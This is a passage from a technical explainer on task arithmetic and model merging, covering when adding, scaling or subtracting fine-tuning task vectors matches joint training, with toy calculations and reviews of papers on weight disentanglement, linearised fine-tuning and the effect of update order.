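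The theorem compares the edited model with the run at half the learning rate, not directly with the real checkpoint. After two steps, the gap is 0.905 − 0.9025 = 0.0025, which again matches the derived formula exactly. For K steps, the same calculation multiplies the second-order term by K(K − 1)/2, which is 1 for two steps and 190 for twenty. This gives a gap of 0.475 after twenty steps, but the true gap is 0.202. The second-order term no longer estimates the error accurately because the neglected higher-order terms have become too large.

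A small enough learning rate makes the gap of order η² negligible if the number of steps stays fixed, but people who lower the learning rate usually train for longer to compensate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 20 steps, the scalar run ends at 0.818, about where it ended after two steps at 0.1. Adding half the task vector now gives 0.9090, and training at half the rate gives 0.9046. The gap has grown from 0.0025 to 0.0044, although the learning rate is ten times smaller. For the gap to be small, the total amount of training must be small, measured roughly by the learning rate times the number of steps times the curvature.

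The same example helps explain why gradient ascent ruined CLIP's ImageNet accuracy in Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, while negation mostly preserved it. By the argument for addition, subtracting a one-step task vector is exactly one step of gradient ascent. But their runs had 2,000 updates, and over many updates the two methods give different results. Descent slows as it approaches a minimum, whereas ascent on a loss like this one speeds up as it climbs. Twenty steps of ascent take the scalar model from 1 to 6.73, but subtracting the twenty-step task vector takes it only to 1.88.

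### Scaling a vector or lowering the learning rate

Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vector Descent*, analysed the first two rows of that table for runs on minibatches. Let g_i and H_i now stand for the gradient and Hessian on the i-th minibatch, both at the starting weights. After L updates the task vector is

τ = −η(g₁ + … + g_L) + η²C + terms in η³ and higher powers

The correction C is the sum, over all minibatches, of each minibatch's Hessian times the sum of all the earlier gradients. It arises because each update changes the point at which the next gradient is computed. With two minibatches, C is H₂g₁. Swapping their order makes it H₁g₂, so the order of the data affects the task vector.

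Multiplying the task vector by λ also multiplies the correction by λ, giving λη²C. Lowering the learning rate to λη instead gives a correction of λ²η²C. In the two-step scalar run, C is 1, so the correction is 0.005 with the scaled task vector and 0.0025 with the lower learning rate. Both methods also subtract 0.1 from the starting weight, so the final weights are 0.905 and 0.9025, respectively.

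Halving a finished task vector can differ from training at half the learning rate because the original run computed its second gradient at the point reached by a full-sized first step. The halved vector still includes that gradient, scaled down, while a run at half the learning rate computes its second gradient at a different point.

Baumann and colleagues tested which method is better for a model that keeps learning from new sources. They trained the smallest GPT-2 model on ten kinds of text, using L consecutive minibatches of one kind before moving to another. After every L minibatches, they kept only a fraction λ of the change in weights and continued training from the resulting weights. They measured the average reduction in bits per token across all ten kinds, which tracks how well the model predicts text.

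With stretches of 512 minibatches, keeping 60% of each task vector gave a gain of 0.463. Keeping the whole vector gave 0.412 when training at 60% of the learning rate and 0.386 at the full rate. With stretches of a single minibatch, scaling the vector and lowering the rate gave nearly identical results, which fits the formula because C is zero when there are no earlier gradients.

In another experiment, they trained a model with 360 million weights on 200 books and scaled the task vector after each book. Scaling beat training at the matching lower learning rate in all 12 comparisons. With the best settings tried for each method, scaling produced a 12.1% larger gain than using the full vectors. But at the lowest learning rate they tested, scaling reduced the gain.

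The formula explains why the two methods differ, but it cannot say which will score higher. For that, Baumann and colleagues use another approximation. Let F be the average loss over all the data sources, with gradient ∇F and Hessian H_F at the starting weights. If F is roughly quadratic along the task vector, and curves upward in that direction, the best scaling coefficient is

λ* = −(∇F · τ) / (τᵀH_F τ)

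limited to values between 0 and 1. Doubling the length of τ doubles the top of this fraction and quadruples the bottom, so the best λ halves. That would explain why long stretches benefited most from scaling, on the assumption that longer training stretches the vector without turning it. The formula for λ* holds for a task vector from any optimiser, but the expansion with the correction C assumes plain gradient descent. The experiments used the optimiser AdamW, so their agreement with the expansion is suggestive rather than a strict test.

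### Ordinary epochs and optimisers

The theorem's first epoch is a single update on the whole training set. An ordinary epoch has many updates, so a model trained for one epoch has already built up the kind of error that appears in the theorem only after the first epoch. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out minibatch noise. The exact result therefore doesn't apply to a typical model fine-tuned for one epoch, although the approximation may still be good if the learning rate is low and the run is short.

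The optimiser matters too. Developers often fine-tune with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each entry of the gradient by a running measure of its recent size. On the first step, Adam therefore moves every weight by about the learning rate, η, regardless of the gradient's size. Suppose one task's gradient for some weight is −4 and another's is 1. Adam raises the weight by about η on the first task and lowers it by about η on the second, so adding the two task vectors leaves it roughly unchanged. In joint training, the combined gradient is −3, so Adam raises the weight.

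With Adam, adding task vectors and training jointly can already differ after one step, by an amount proportional to η rather than η². Zhou and colleagues suggest treating Adam as an approximation to gradient descent, which supports the intuition but doesn't extend the theorem to Adam. Crisostomi lists minibatch descent with momentum, Adam and AdamW as open cases.

Zhou and colleagues also bound the sum in their error term. The bound applies to feed-forward classifiers, which pass each input through a fixed sequence of layers, and requires the inputs and weight matrices to be limited in size. They note that it does not extend to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The bound grows with the number of tasks, with K(K − 1)/2, and with the largest gradient and Hessian the network could have.

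The error bound in the main text includes the factor |λT − 1|, which is zero for plain averaging, where λ = 1/T. That would mean averaging has no second-order error, but the example with tasks A and B used plain averaging and had a gap of 0.045. The appendix has λT + 1 instead, which avoids this problem.

The other problem is that the proof wrongly assumes the outputs of ReLU networks, a common type whose units replace negative numbers with zero, have zero second derivatives with respect to the weights. It bases this on the networks being piecewise linear. They are piecewise linear in their inputs, but a network with several layers multiplies weights together, and even the product of two weights, the toy output from earlier, has a nonzero mixed second derivative.

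The printed limits are therefore not safe to use as numerical guarantees. But the expansion for two steps does not depend on them, and it holds for full-batch gradient descent on any network, including a transformer, if the loss is smooth enough and the steps are small.

### Measurements from longer runs

Zhou and colleagues argue that the theory still matters for longer training, based on gradients they measured while fine-tuning on seven image-classification tasks. They divided the length of each epoch's gradient by the total over five epochs. The first epoch had the largest share, though its lead was smaller for some datasets, including RESISC45 (satellite scenes) and DTD (textures).

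They also compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The gradients from the first five epochs all had a similarity above 0.8 with the gradient from the first epoch. They think this is why merging models after one epoch works about as well as merging fully trained ones.

A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, which is strong but far from perfect agreement. It is also unclear which vectors the figure compares. Crisostomi says the measurement compares the whole task vector after one epoch with the one after k epochs. He reports that the similarity is above 0.8 at epoch 2 for every task and stays above 0.6 through epoch 10.

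Comparing cumulative task vectors would be weaker evidence, because the later vector contains the earlier one. If the second epoch moved the weights half as far as the first, in a perpendicular direction, the task vectors after one and two epochs would still have a cosine similarity of 0.89. The similarity could therefore be high even if the weights had changed direction sharply. This objection does not apply if the figure compares the gradients of separate epochs, as Zhou and colleagues describe it.

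Even a perfect score would not show how well an edited model approximates real fine-tuning. In the scalar example, every gradient points the same way, so all the cosines are 1, and the first step has the largest gradient. Yet after 20 steps, half the task vector gave 0.561, while a run at half the learning rate gave 0.358. If a task's gradients all point in roughly one direction, its task vector resembles a single long gradient step. Joint training instead takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, and those gradients depend on where the other tasks have moved the model.

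The measurements come from one task at a time, so they can't show how large this effect is. To find out, someone would have to train a joint model for the same number of steps and measure its distance from the edited one.

### One merge and many joint steps

Another line of theory compares task arithmetic with federated learning, in which several devices train copies of one model on their own data. A server averages the changes, sends the new model back to the devices, and repeats the process. *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning* (Tao, Mason and colleagues, 2024) points out that task arithmetic is one round of this procedure, with each task corresponding to a device. The match is exact for any number of minibatch updates because the two formulas are the same. This doesn't mean that merging produces the same model as joint training, but it lets researchers apply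 existing results about federated learning that stops after one round.

The main result that Tao and colleagues borrow concerns the worst case for plain averaging. It assumes convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys, and it gives every task the same learning rate and number of updates, K. The limit on how far the merged model's joint loss exceeds the best possible one has four terms. Two of them come from minibatch noise and shrink as K grows. The other two remain however long the tasks train. Up to constant factors, they are

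MB² and (Mζ²B⁴)^(1/3)

where M is an upper limit on the curvature of the losses, B limits the distance from the base to the joint optimum, and ζ measures how strongly the tasks' gradients disagree at that optimum. Tasks A and B disagree in this way. At the joint optimum of −0.4, their gradients are −2.4 and +2.4, so they cancel in joint training, but neither task would stop there if trained alone.

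Real networks do not have convex losses, so the result is a guide to what can go wrong, not a prediction for CLIP or Llama. It does suggest merging repeatedly during training, because R rounds of training and merging reduce the term MB² to MB²/R. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) reports that repeated rounds of short training and merging consistently gave a lower multi-task loss than a single merge at the end. By the one-step theorem, merging after every full-batch step is equivalent to joint training. But repeated merging loses much of the convenience of task arithmetic, because it needs the training data for every task and cannot start from models that other people have already fine-tuned.

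For one-step vectors with plain gradient descent, a better choice of λ, perhaps a separate one for each task, could close the gap instead, because the joint update is a combination of the task vectors. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this for ordinary fine-tuned models in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*. They merged CLIP models for nine image tasks, then trained the merged model jointly on the tenth of the training data they had held back. Accuracy rose by 17.66 points.

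They then split the change in weights into a part that some combination of the nine task vectors could produce and a remainder that no combination could. The remainder was 11 times as long as the first part. Applying only the first part lowered accuracy by 0.04 points.

The difference in length is not very surprising, because nine vectors cover only nine directions among millions, and almost any further training would move the weights mostly outside them. Their search for the best coefficients, which they ran in three ways on the same held-back data, is more informative. For all four merging methods they tested, the best combination they found still scored below the model they had trained jointly from the merged weights. For plain task arithmetic on the image tasks, joint training kept this advantage even with only one example per class.

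## Theory and measurement: when task vectors can be added without interference

Matching joint training is a demanding standard for a merged model. A weaker standard is to match, on each task, the model fine-tuned on that task alone. Whether a merged model meets this weaker standard depends on how the network's outputs change when several task vectors are applied to its weights at once.

### The linearised model

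The outputs of a network depend on its weights in a complicated way, but over a short enough distance a straight-line approximation works well. A linearised model uses that approximation everywhere:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ_base) + ∇f(x; θ_base) · (θ − θ_base)

Here f(x; θ) is the network's output for input x at weights θ, and ∇f is the gradient of that output, not the loss. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The linearised model is linear in its weights, but its output can still be a nonlinear function of the input image or text.

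The toy output from earlier is the product of two weights, and its gradient at the base weights (1.0, 2.0) is (2, 1).

| Edit | Real output | Linearised output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Add the review vector (0.4, −0.1) | 2.66 | 2.7 |
| Add the news vector (−0.1, 0.6) | 2.34 | 2.4 |
| Add both | 3.25 | 3.1 |
| Subtract the review vector | 1.26 | 1.3 |

In the linearised column, the separate changes of 0.7 and 0.4 add up to exactly 1.1, and subtracting a vector exactly reverses adding it. Linearity makes interference between tasks easy to calculate, but doesn't reduce it. If the input is an Amazon review, the news vector should have no effect on the output, yet it moves the linearised output from 2.7 to 3.1.

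In the linearised model, adding the news vector leaves the output for this input unchanged only if ∇f · τ_news = 0. A vector of (−0.1, 0.2) would satisfy this, since 2 × (−0.1) + 1 × 0.2 = 0. In the real model, adding this vector to the review model would change the output only from 2.66 to 2.73.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, called the missing condition weight disentanglement. Suppose that each task t has its own set of inputs, D_t, and that these sets do not overlap. A network is weight disentangled for a group of task vectors if

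f(x; θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; λ₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; λ_Tτ_T)

where each g_t is zero for inputs outside D_t, and g₀ is zero for inputs inside any of the sets. On a review, every term except the review task's vanishes, so the merged model gives the same output as the review model with the same λ. On an input that belongs to none of the tasks, it gives the same output as the base.

The functions g_t can be nonlinear, so a network can be disentangled without being linear. A disentangled network can also perform badly on every task, because the definition only requires that the task vectors not interfere with each other. Even perfect disentanglement would not make a merged model equivalent to a jointly trained one. Joint training on reviews and news might improve the model on both, while a disentangled merge can do no better on reviews than the review vector does alone.

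To measure how much two task vectors interfere, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined a disentanglement error. It is the share of task 1's test inputs on which the merged model and the task 1 model predict different classes, plus the corresponding share for task 2. They computed it for CLIP models on a grid of 400 pairs of scaling coefficients between −3 and 3, using 2,048 test images per dataset.

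The error was low near the base model and rose when both coefficients exceeded 1. A tiny edit changes hardly any predictions in any network, which explains some of the low error, so the size of the low-error region is more informative. That region was larger in bigger CLIP models, and larger still when the same vectors were applied to linearised versions of the models.

### Fine-tuning the linearised model

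Earlier work had suggested that task arithmetic succeeds because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network is already almost linear. To test this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took ordinary task vectors for the eight image tasks from the 2022 experiments and inserted them into linearised CLIP models. They then tried a second approach, fine-tuning the linearised models themselves. The table gives the average accuracy of the merged models, followed by its share of what the corresponding single-task models achieved:

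| Method | Smallest CLIP model | Largest CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no editing | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary vectors in the ordinary model | 71.4% (share 76.5%) | 85.1% (share 88.8%) |
| Ordinary vectors in the linearised model | 57.1% (share 81.9%) | 75.2% (share 90.0%) |
| Vectors from linearised fine-tuning | 76.5% (share 85.4%) | 88.5% (share 93.5%) |

Accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points when task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning were applied to the linearised model, so ordinary task arithmetic must depend on the nonlinear part of the network. But the linearised model kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy after merging, which fits its lower disentanglement error. Fine-tuning the linearised model directly recovered most of the lost single-task accuracy and kept the reduction in interference.

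The gains on negation were larger. With the same limit on loss of ImageNet accuracy, subtracting one of these vectors cut the smallest model's accuracy on the target task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary vectors.

Less interference does not always give a better model. On an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet labels instead of text descriptions, linearised fine-tuning raised the share that survived merging from 52.2% to 66.1%, but weakened the single-task models so much that merged accuracy fell from 54.9% to 41.8%.

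Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also repeated the addition experiment from random weights, without pre-training. In the smallest architecture, linearised fine-tuning reached 27.8% on single tasks, but the merged model scored 3.8%, no better than the untrained network's 5.3%. This is the clearest evidence that linearity is not enough, because the outputs of these linearised models add exactly and the merge still failed. With ordinary fine-tuning, scores also fell, from 48.5% on single tasks to 5.5% after merging. They conclude that weight disentanglement develops during pre-training.

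The explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which for two inputs is the dot product of the model's output gradients at those inputs. Fine-tuning a linearised model on one task changes its output on a new input by a weighted sum of these dot products, one for each training example. If satellite photographs and photographs of cars have nearly perpendicular gradients, training on the satellite photographs barely changes the model's outputs on the cars.

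In a CLIP model fine-tuned on satellite scenes, the kernel's main patterns of output change were concentrated on satellite images and much weaker on cars. By contrast, in untrained networks whose inputs lie evenly around a ring, the patterns are waves that run all the way round, and the paper concludes that task arithmetic is impossible there. That conclusion is a little too strong, because an infinite sum of waves can vanish along a whole stretch of the ring, even though a finite sum can't.

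A linearised model takes two to three times as long to run as the original network, and computing its training gradients takes about twice as much compute. The method must also be applied before fine-tuning starts, so it doesn't help someone merging models that other people have released. A merge made this way is closest to a set of linearised fine-tuning runs, whereas an edited model is usually meant to approximate ordinary fine-tuning.

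### Approximate linearity is enough

Linearised models can still interfere, so later methods penalise the interference during training. The penalty is the average squared size of ∇f · τ on inputs from the other tasks, the same quantity that was zero for the harmless vector in the toy model. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) introduces a version, TAK, that replaces the other tasks' data with a compact summary of their gradients.

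Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, asked whether an ordinary network could have the same advantages. Their method, DELTA, trains a linearised "teacher" and an ordinary "student" side by side from the same base model. It trains both on the task with the interference penalty, which it calculates from a broad reference dataset so that nobody needs to know in advance which tasks will be merged.

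DELTA adds a loss term that rewards the student for matching the teacher's activations in the last hidden layer. At each step, it scales both task vectors by the same random number between 0.5 and 1 before comparing activations, so the student learns to match the teacher across that range, not only at full scale.

The authors compared the methods on the same eight image tasks. These are their results with the best λ for each method:

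| Method | Merged accuracy, smallest CLIP | Merged accuracy, largest CLIP | Target accuracy after negation, smallest CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.5% | 84.5% | 20.4% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 88.0% | 9.3% |
| Linearised with penalty (TAK) | 86.1% | 91.6% | 2.8% |
| DELTA | 88.3% | 92.7% | 9.6% |
| Separate ordinary models | 92.8% | 95.8% | – |

DELTA was best at addition, but the penalised linearised models were much better at negation. DELTA was far less sensitive to λ than ordinary fine-tuning. When eight ordinary task vectors were added at λ = 1, the smallest model scored 32.0%, worse than the unedited base, while DELTA scored 88.3%.

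Sommariva and colleagues conclude that task arithmetic needs updates to be localised but only approximately linear. The finished student was very close to linear, so its success alone is little evidence of how much nonlinearity a merge can tolerate. Their comparison of partial versions is more useful. Matching the teacher contributed most to linearity, while the penalty did most to confine each vector's effect to its own task. Of the two partial versions, the one with only the penalty came closer to the full method's accuracy, which suggests that localisation matters more than linearity.

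On the largest CLIP model, DELTA's merged model kept 99.5% of the accuracy of DELTA's own single-task models, but its average accuracy was only about 97% of the average for ordinary fine-tuned models. Ilharco and colleagues reported 99.4% for joint training on these tasks, so DELTA appears to close much of the gap, although the two papers' training runs are not directly comparable. The merged model runs as fast as an ordinary one, but each training step took nearly four times as long in the DELTA paper's timings.

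In a smaller experiment, they fine-tuned a one-billion-weight Llama model separately for helpful answers and for concise ones, then merged the two. The formal definition of disentanglement doesn't fit this case, because both vectors are supposed to affect the same answers. They left out the interference penalty and kept only the imitation of a linearised teacher. The trade-off between helpfulness and concision was close to that of fully linearised models. Near-linear behaviour can therefore be useful even when localisation isn't the goal.

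### Related, unrelated and contradictory tasks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved results for a transformer without linearising it. To make the mathematics manageable, they used a single layer, a single attention head and simplified data.

Each input is a collection of tokens, each of which is a vector. Every task has two possible labels and one pattern, a unit vector μ. Some tokens equal μ, some equal −μ, and the rest don't affect the label, which depends on whether μ or −μ is more common. The correlation between two tasks is the dot product of their patterns, ρ = μ₁ · μ₂. It is positive for aligned tasks, zero for unrelated ones, and negative for contradictory ones, where evidence for a label in one task tends to be evidence against it in the other.

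The analysis of the merged weights θ_base + τ₁ + λτ₂ assumes that each fine-tuning run is long enough, with large enough batches, to reach a small error on its own task.

Adding two task vectors, with weight λ on the second, provably gives a model with small error on both tasks if ρ ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 1 − ρ + β, where β is a small constant. When the tasks are aligned, λ can be smaller because the first vector already helps with the second task. However, the bound on task 1's error grows by |λ|β, so λ can't be arbitrarily large. For contradictory tasks, the analysis gives no λ that works for both.

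**Negation** aims to produce a merged model that does well on task 1 and badly on task 2. For unrelated tasks, λ can be zero or moderately negative. For contradictory tasks, it must be negative, within a limit proportional to 1/ρ². For aligned tasks, there is a guarantee only if the correlation is not too close to 1, and it requires λ to be zero or slightly positive, so it does not cover actual negation.

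The proof of the negation result starts fine-tuning from random weights, so the starting model has never learned task 2. The result therefore counts task 2 as "unlearned" even at λ = 0, when the merge leaves out task 2's vector altogether. The theorem describes which vectors one can subtract without hurting performance on task 1, but it doesn't show that subtraction removes an ability that a pre-trained model already had.

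In this theory, addition also works from random weights, whereas it failed from random weights in the image experiments. This is probably because the theory assumes data in which unrelated tasks have exactly perpendicular patterns. Tasks on real images aren't separated this way until the model has learned useful features through pre-training.

Li and colleagues tested the role of correlation with an image classifier that had to tell odd digits from even ones. They coloured the digits red or green so that colour was a clue to the answer, and varied the clue between tasks. They estimated correlation from the similarity of the fine-tuned models' outputs. For each goal, the table shows the best λ they found:

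| Relation between tasks | Correlation | Addition: accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 | Removing task 2: accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.16 | 91.8%, 88.4% | 95.0%, 50.3% |
| Aligned | 0.89 | 95.6%, 92.5% | 95.2%, 90.5% |
| Contradictory | −0.85 | 79.5%, 62.5% | 94.2%, 5.0% |

Guessing gives about 50% accuracy, so removal worked almost perfectly for the unrelated tasks and not at all for the aligned ones. In the contradictory case, accuracy on task 2 fell far below guessing, much as happened when Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the handwritten-digit vector from CLIP.

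An experiment with Phi-1.5, a Microsoft language model with 1.3 billion weights, is a better test of forgetting. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on two *Harry Potter* books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector for the first *Harry Potter* book. A score for how closely the model reproduced each text fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second *Harry Potter* book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. Because the edit removed almost as much of the second book as of the first, anyone who used the edited model to find out what the model had learned from the first book would wrongly include much of what it had learned from the second.

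**Analogy.** The third theorem covers a new task whose pattern is partly a mixture of the old ones. If γ_i is the correlation between the new task and old task i, then adding λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … gives a small error on the new task when

Σ λ_iγ_i ≥ 1 + c, Σ λ_iγ_i² ≥ 1 + c and |λ_i|β ≤ c for every i

for some c between 0 and 1. With a single old task and γ = 0.5, the second condition requires λ to be more than 4, so a weak resemblance needs a very large edit, which the third condition may forbid. The theorem also assumes that the old tasks are unrelated to each other. This fits the usual analogies badly, because recognising dogs in sketches and recognising dogs in photographs are plainly related.

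On another pair of coloured-digit tasks, the best combination scored 91.7% on a new task, compared with 88.1% for the better of the two fine-tuned models and 92.2% for a model fine-tuned on the new task. That is close to real fine-tuning, but the authors chose the coefficients, 1.2 and −0.6, by comparing the accuracy of 676 pairs on the new task itself.

The theorem as printed doesn't guarantee this success. With the measured correlations of 0.79 and −0.64, the second sum is only 0.51, below the required 1 + c. When comparing theory with experiment, the authors lower the requirement to 0.2 + c, on the grounds that real classification may need a smaller margin. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But since the threshold was adjusted, the agreement is not a strict test of the theorem.

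### Measurements on nine language models

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, tested several assumptions behind task arithmetic on nine transformers with 82 million to 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA for 300 updates on a mixture of five language tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering yes-or-no questions. They then made small changes to the resulting weights. They chose the properties to test and the pass marks before the main measurements.

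If the loss is linear along a direction, moving a distance σ one way raises it by as much as moving σ the other way lowers it. The test for linearity divided the difference between the rise and the fall by their sum, and a result below 0.10 passed. For example, a rise of 1.05 and a fall of 0.95 would give 0.05. Along the gradient, the median result for all nine models passed up to σ = 0.01, the largest distance in the main test. In tests at larger distances on three models, the linear range ended anywhere from 0.01 to beyond 1, depending on the model and task.

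Moving the weights a distance of 0.01 changed accuracy by at most two percentage points in 13 of 15 combinations of model and task. That distance is also much shorter than a typical training step. At the learning rate of 0.0002 that produced the starting weights, a first AdamW step moves each weight by about 0.0002. For GPT-Neo, one of the models, which has 4.7 million trainable LoRA weights, the total length of that step is about 0.0002 × √4,700,000, or 0.43.

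An AdamW step doesn't follow the gradient exactly, and the loss may stay predictable over longer distances in other directions. The gradient still predicted which random changes with lengths between 0.5 and 3.6 would help, with median correlations of 0.70 to 1.00. But the result for σ = 0.01 doesn't show that the loss is linear along a whole task vector.

One experiment tested whether the effects of two task vectors on activations add up, using vectors from 40-step fine-tuning runs. Activations at one layer were averaged over 16 film-review prompts. The additivity error is the length of the difference between the change the vectors produce together and the sum of the changes they produce separately, divided by the total length of the separate changes. In the toy model, the separate changes are 0.66 and 0.34 and the combined change is 1.25, so the error is 0.25.

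At full strength, the median errors ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, and four of the nine models exceeded the pass mark of 0.15, including both models with 7 billion weights. The error grew roughly in proportion to the scaling coefficient λ, and every model passed when λ was about 0.3 or below. The toy model behaves the same way, with an error of 0.07 at λ = 0.3. The discrepancy comes from products of the two changes, so it scales with λ², while the changes themselves scale with λ.

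This pattern helps explain why merges often work best with λ well below 1. It fits less well with the finding that larger CLIP models interfere less, because the largest language models here were among the worst. However, the CLIP test counted changed predictions on each task's own inputs, while the language-model test measured activations on one small set of prompts. Activations could add perfectly while the tasks still interfered, as in the linearised toy model, or they could fail to add without changing any answers.

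Some methods assume that a task's important gradient directions stay fixed during training. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko estimated the ten main directions after eight steps of training on yes-or-no questions, then checked them at intervals. Within 16 to 80 steps, the overlap with the original directions had dropped by more than random sampling would cause. For seven of the nine models, this drop appeared at step 16, the first check. A drop of only 0.02 counted as rotation, but the overlap later fell to between 0.02 and 0.17. Directions measured near the start are therefore unreliable for the rest of even a short run.

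### The order of two updates

If the order of training on two tasks changes the final model, the sum of their task vectors can match at most one of the two results, because the sum is the same in either order.

Order matters here for the same reason as it did for minibatches: the first step changes the gradient for the second. With one gradient step on each of tasks A and B, both at learning rate η, the total changes are

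A then B: −η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

B then A: −η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

up to terms in η³. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B). Mathematicians call the expression in brackets a Lie bracket. It is zero when each task's step changes the other task's gradient by the same amount.

We can check the formula on the single-weight tasks from the previous section. At the starting weight of 0, g_A = −2, g_B = 4, H_A = 1 and H_B = 4, so the bracket is 4 × (−2) − 1 × 4 = −12. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts a difference of −0.12. Stepping on A then B ends at −0.28, and B then A ends at −0.16, which gives exactly that difference. Adding the two separate steps gives −0.2, which matches neither result.

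To compare models, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko divided the difference between the endpoints by the length of the A-then-B change. The predicted ratio is ηκ, where

κ = ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / ‖g_A + g_B‖

and the double bars denote length. They measured the ratio directly by taking the steps, and separately calculated ηκ from gradients and Hessians. When both calculations used the same batches of data, the median ratio of measured to predicted values was 1.002.

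This is strong evidence that the expansion and the code are right at these step sizes, but weaker evidence about anything else, because the two calculations are different ways of finding the same quantity from the same data.

Order counted as important once the two endpoints differed by 10% of the distance moved. Across 41 combinations of model, random seed and task pair, the distance at which this happened varied by a factor of at least 650. In 15 of them it was less than 0.01, so order already mattered at distances where the loss along a single gradient was still predictable. Within the same model, κ varied by a factor of up to 15 between task pairs.

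A practical forecast would have to work on new data. The paper tested this on four other models, with up to 14 billion weights, using one sample of examples to calculate the bracket, a second for the training steps, and a third to measure the effect on the loss. The predicted and actual differences between endpoints had a median cosine similarity of 0.043, so their directions were almost unrelated. For the effects on the loss, the forecast was far worse than predicting no effect, with an R² of −560 (a perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting zero every time scores 0).

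The failure is not quite a clean refutation, because in 73 of the 120 cases the method's required step size fell outside the preset range, which made the overall test invalid under the study's own rules. The poor scores come from the remaining 47 cases. When the bracket and the steps shared the same data, the cosine similarity was 0.9987, so the direction seems to depend heavily on which examples are in the sample. The bracket can indicate that order matters for particular batches, but nobody has shown that it can predict how two tasks will affect each other in general.

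### Distances in LoRA coordinates

The distances in these measurements depend on how LoRA stores its changes. LoRA represents the change to a weight matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, BA. Doubling B and halving A leaves the product, and therefore the model's behaviour, the same, but it changes the gradients, the Hessian and the length of any further step. The limit of 0.01 and the values of κ therefore depend on the coordinates the optimiser used and aren't fixed properties of the models.

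The choice of coordinates also affects addition. Adding two LoRA updates factor by factor gives a product with cross terms, in which one task's B multiplies the other task's A. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko added the full weight changes instead, the median additivity error fell from 0.180 to 0.131. But four of the five models that had reached the failure mark in this rerun still failed, so most of the failures came from the nonlinearity of the networks.

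A check on three smaller models suggests the results for order are not specific to LoRA. With full fine-tuning, κ was typically four times as large, and in one case 60 times, so order mattered at even lower learning rates. The predicted threshold still held at the median, but away from it the measured differences were 1.56 times the predicted ones, outside the range the authors had set. They suspect rounding errors at very small step sizes. All of these tests used plain gradient steps, but the authors note that the running averages in AdamW can add an order effect proportional to the learning rate η, and that this effect would dominate when η is small.

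### Which assumptions hold, and at what scale

The best-supported assumption is that a single small change has a predictable effect on the loss. For the typical run of every model tested, this holds along the gradient up to a distance of at least 0.01 in LoRA coordinates. That distance is too short to justify treating a whole fine-tuning run as one linear step. CLIP's ordinary task vectors lost accuracy when the nonlinear part of the network was removed, so they were already outside the linear range.

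Additivity holds over a fraction of a task vector's length. On the narrow activation test, about 0.3 of full strength was safe for all nine language models, while full strength was safe for only five. The distance over which the order of updates can be ignored varies too much between pairs of tasks to give a comparable limit. Someone who wants to replace sequential training on two tasks with a sum of vectors would have to check that pair.

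Localisation is the assumption that matters most for merging, and ordinary fine-tuning satisfies it only partly. Pre-training produces some localisation, and penalties such as those in TAK and DELTA can produce much more, but they require changing how the models are trained. For models already fine-tuned in the ordinary way, the safest merges combine tasks that conflict little and use coefficients well below 1. These experiments support claims only about the finished model's behaviour on each task, because none of them compared an edited model with a checkpoint from partway through a training run.

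## The straight line between two models compared with the real training path

Edited models with λ between 0 and 1 lie on the straight line from the base weights to the fine-tuned weights. Fine-tuning starts and ends at the same two points but can take a different path between them. In the earlier one-weight runs, the path and the line differed only in timing, because a single weight can only move up or down. With two weights, the path can also leave the line.

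### A path that bends

Take a model with two weights, x and y, and the loss

½(10x² + y²)

Training starts at (1, 1), where the loss is 5.5, and heads for the minimum at (0, 0). The loss curves ten times as sharply in x as in y. To get an exact answer, let the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small, so that the weights move continuously. The gradient is 10x for the first weight and y for the second, which gives

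x = e^(−10t) and y = e^(−t), so x = y¹⁰

where t is training time. By the time y has fallen to 0.5, x is about 0.001 and the loss is 0.125. The midpoint of the straight line is (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 1.375, eleven times as high. Training learns the steep direction first, whereas interpolation changes both weights in proportion.

A different λ doesn't solve the problem:

| Model | x | y | Loss |
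|---|---|---|---|
| Real checkpoint | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| λ = 0.5 (same y) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.375 |
| λ = 0.75 (nearest point on the line) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.344 |
| λ = 0.85 (about the same loss) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.124 |

At the real checkpoint, x has nearly reached its final value and y is halfway there, a combination that no point on the line has. The checkpoint's distance from the line is 25% of the task vector's length. Earlier in the run, it reached 35%.

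The loss falls smoothly along both the training path and the straight line, so a plot of the loss along the line alone would show it dropping from 5.5 to 0 but would not show that the training path bends.

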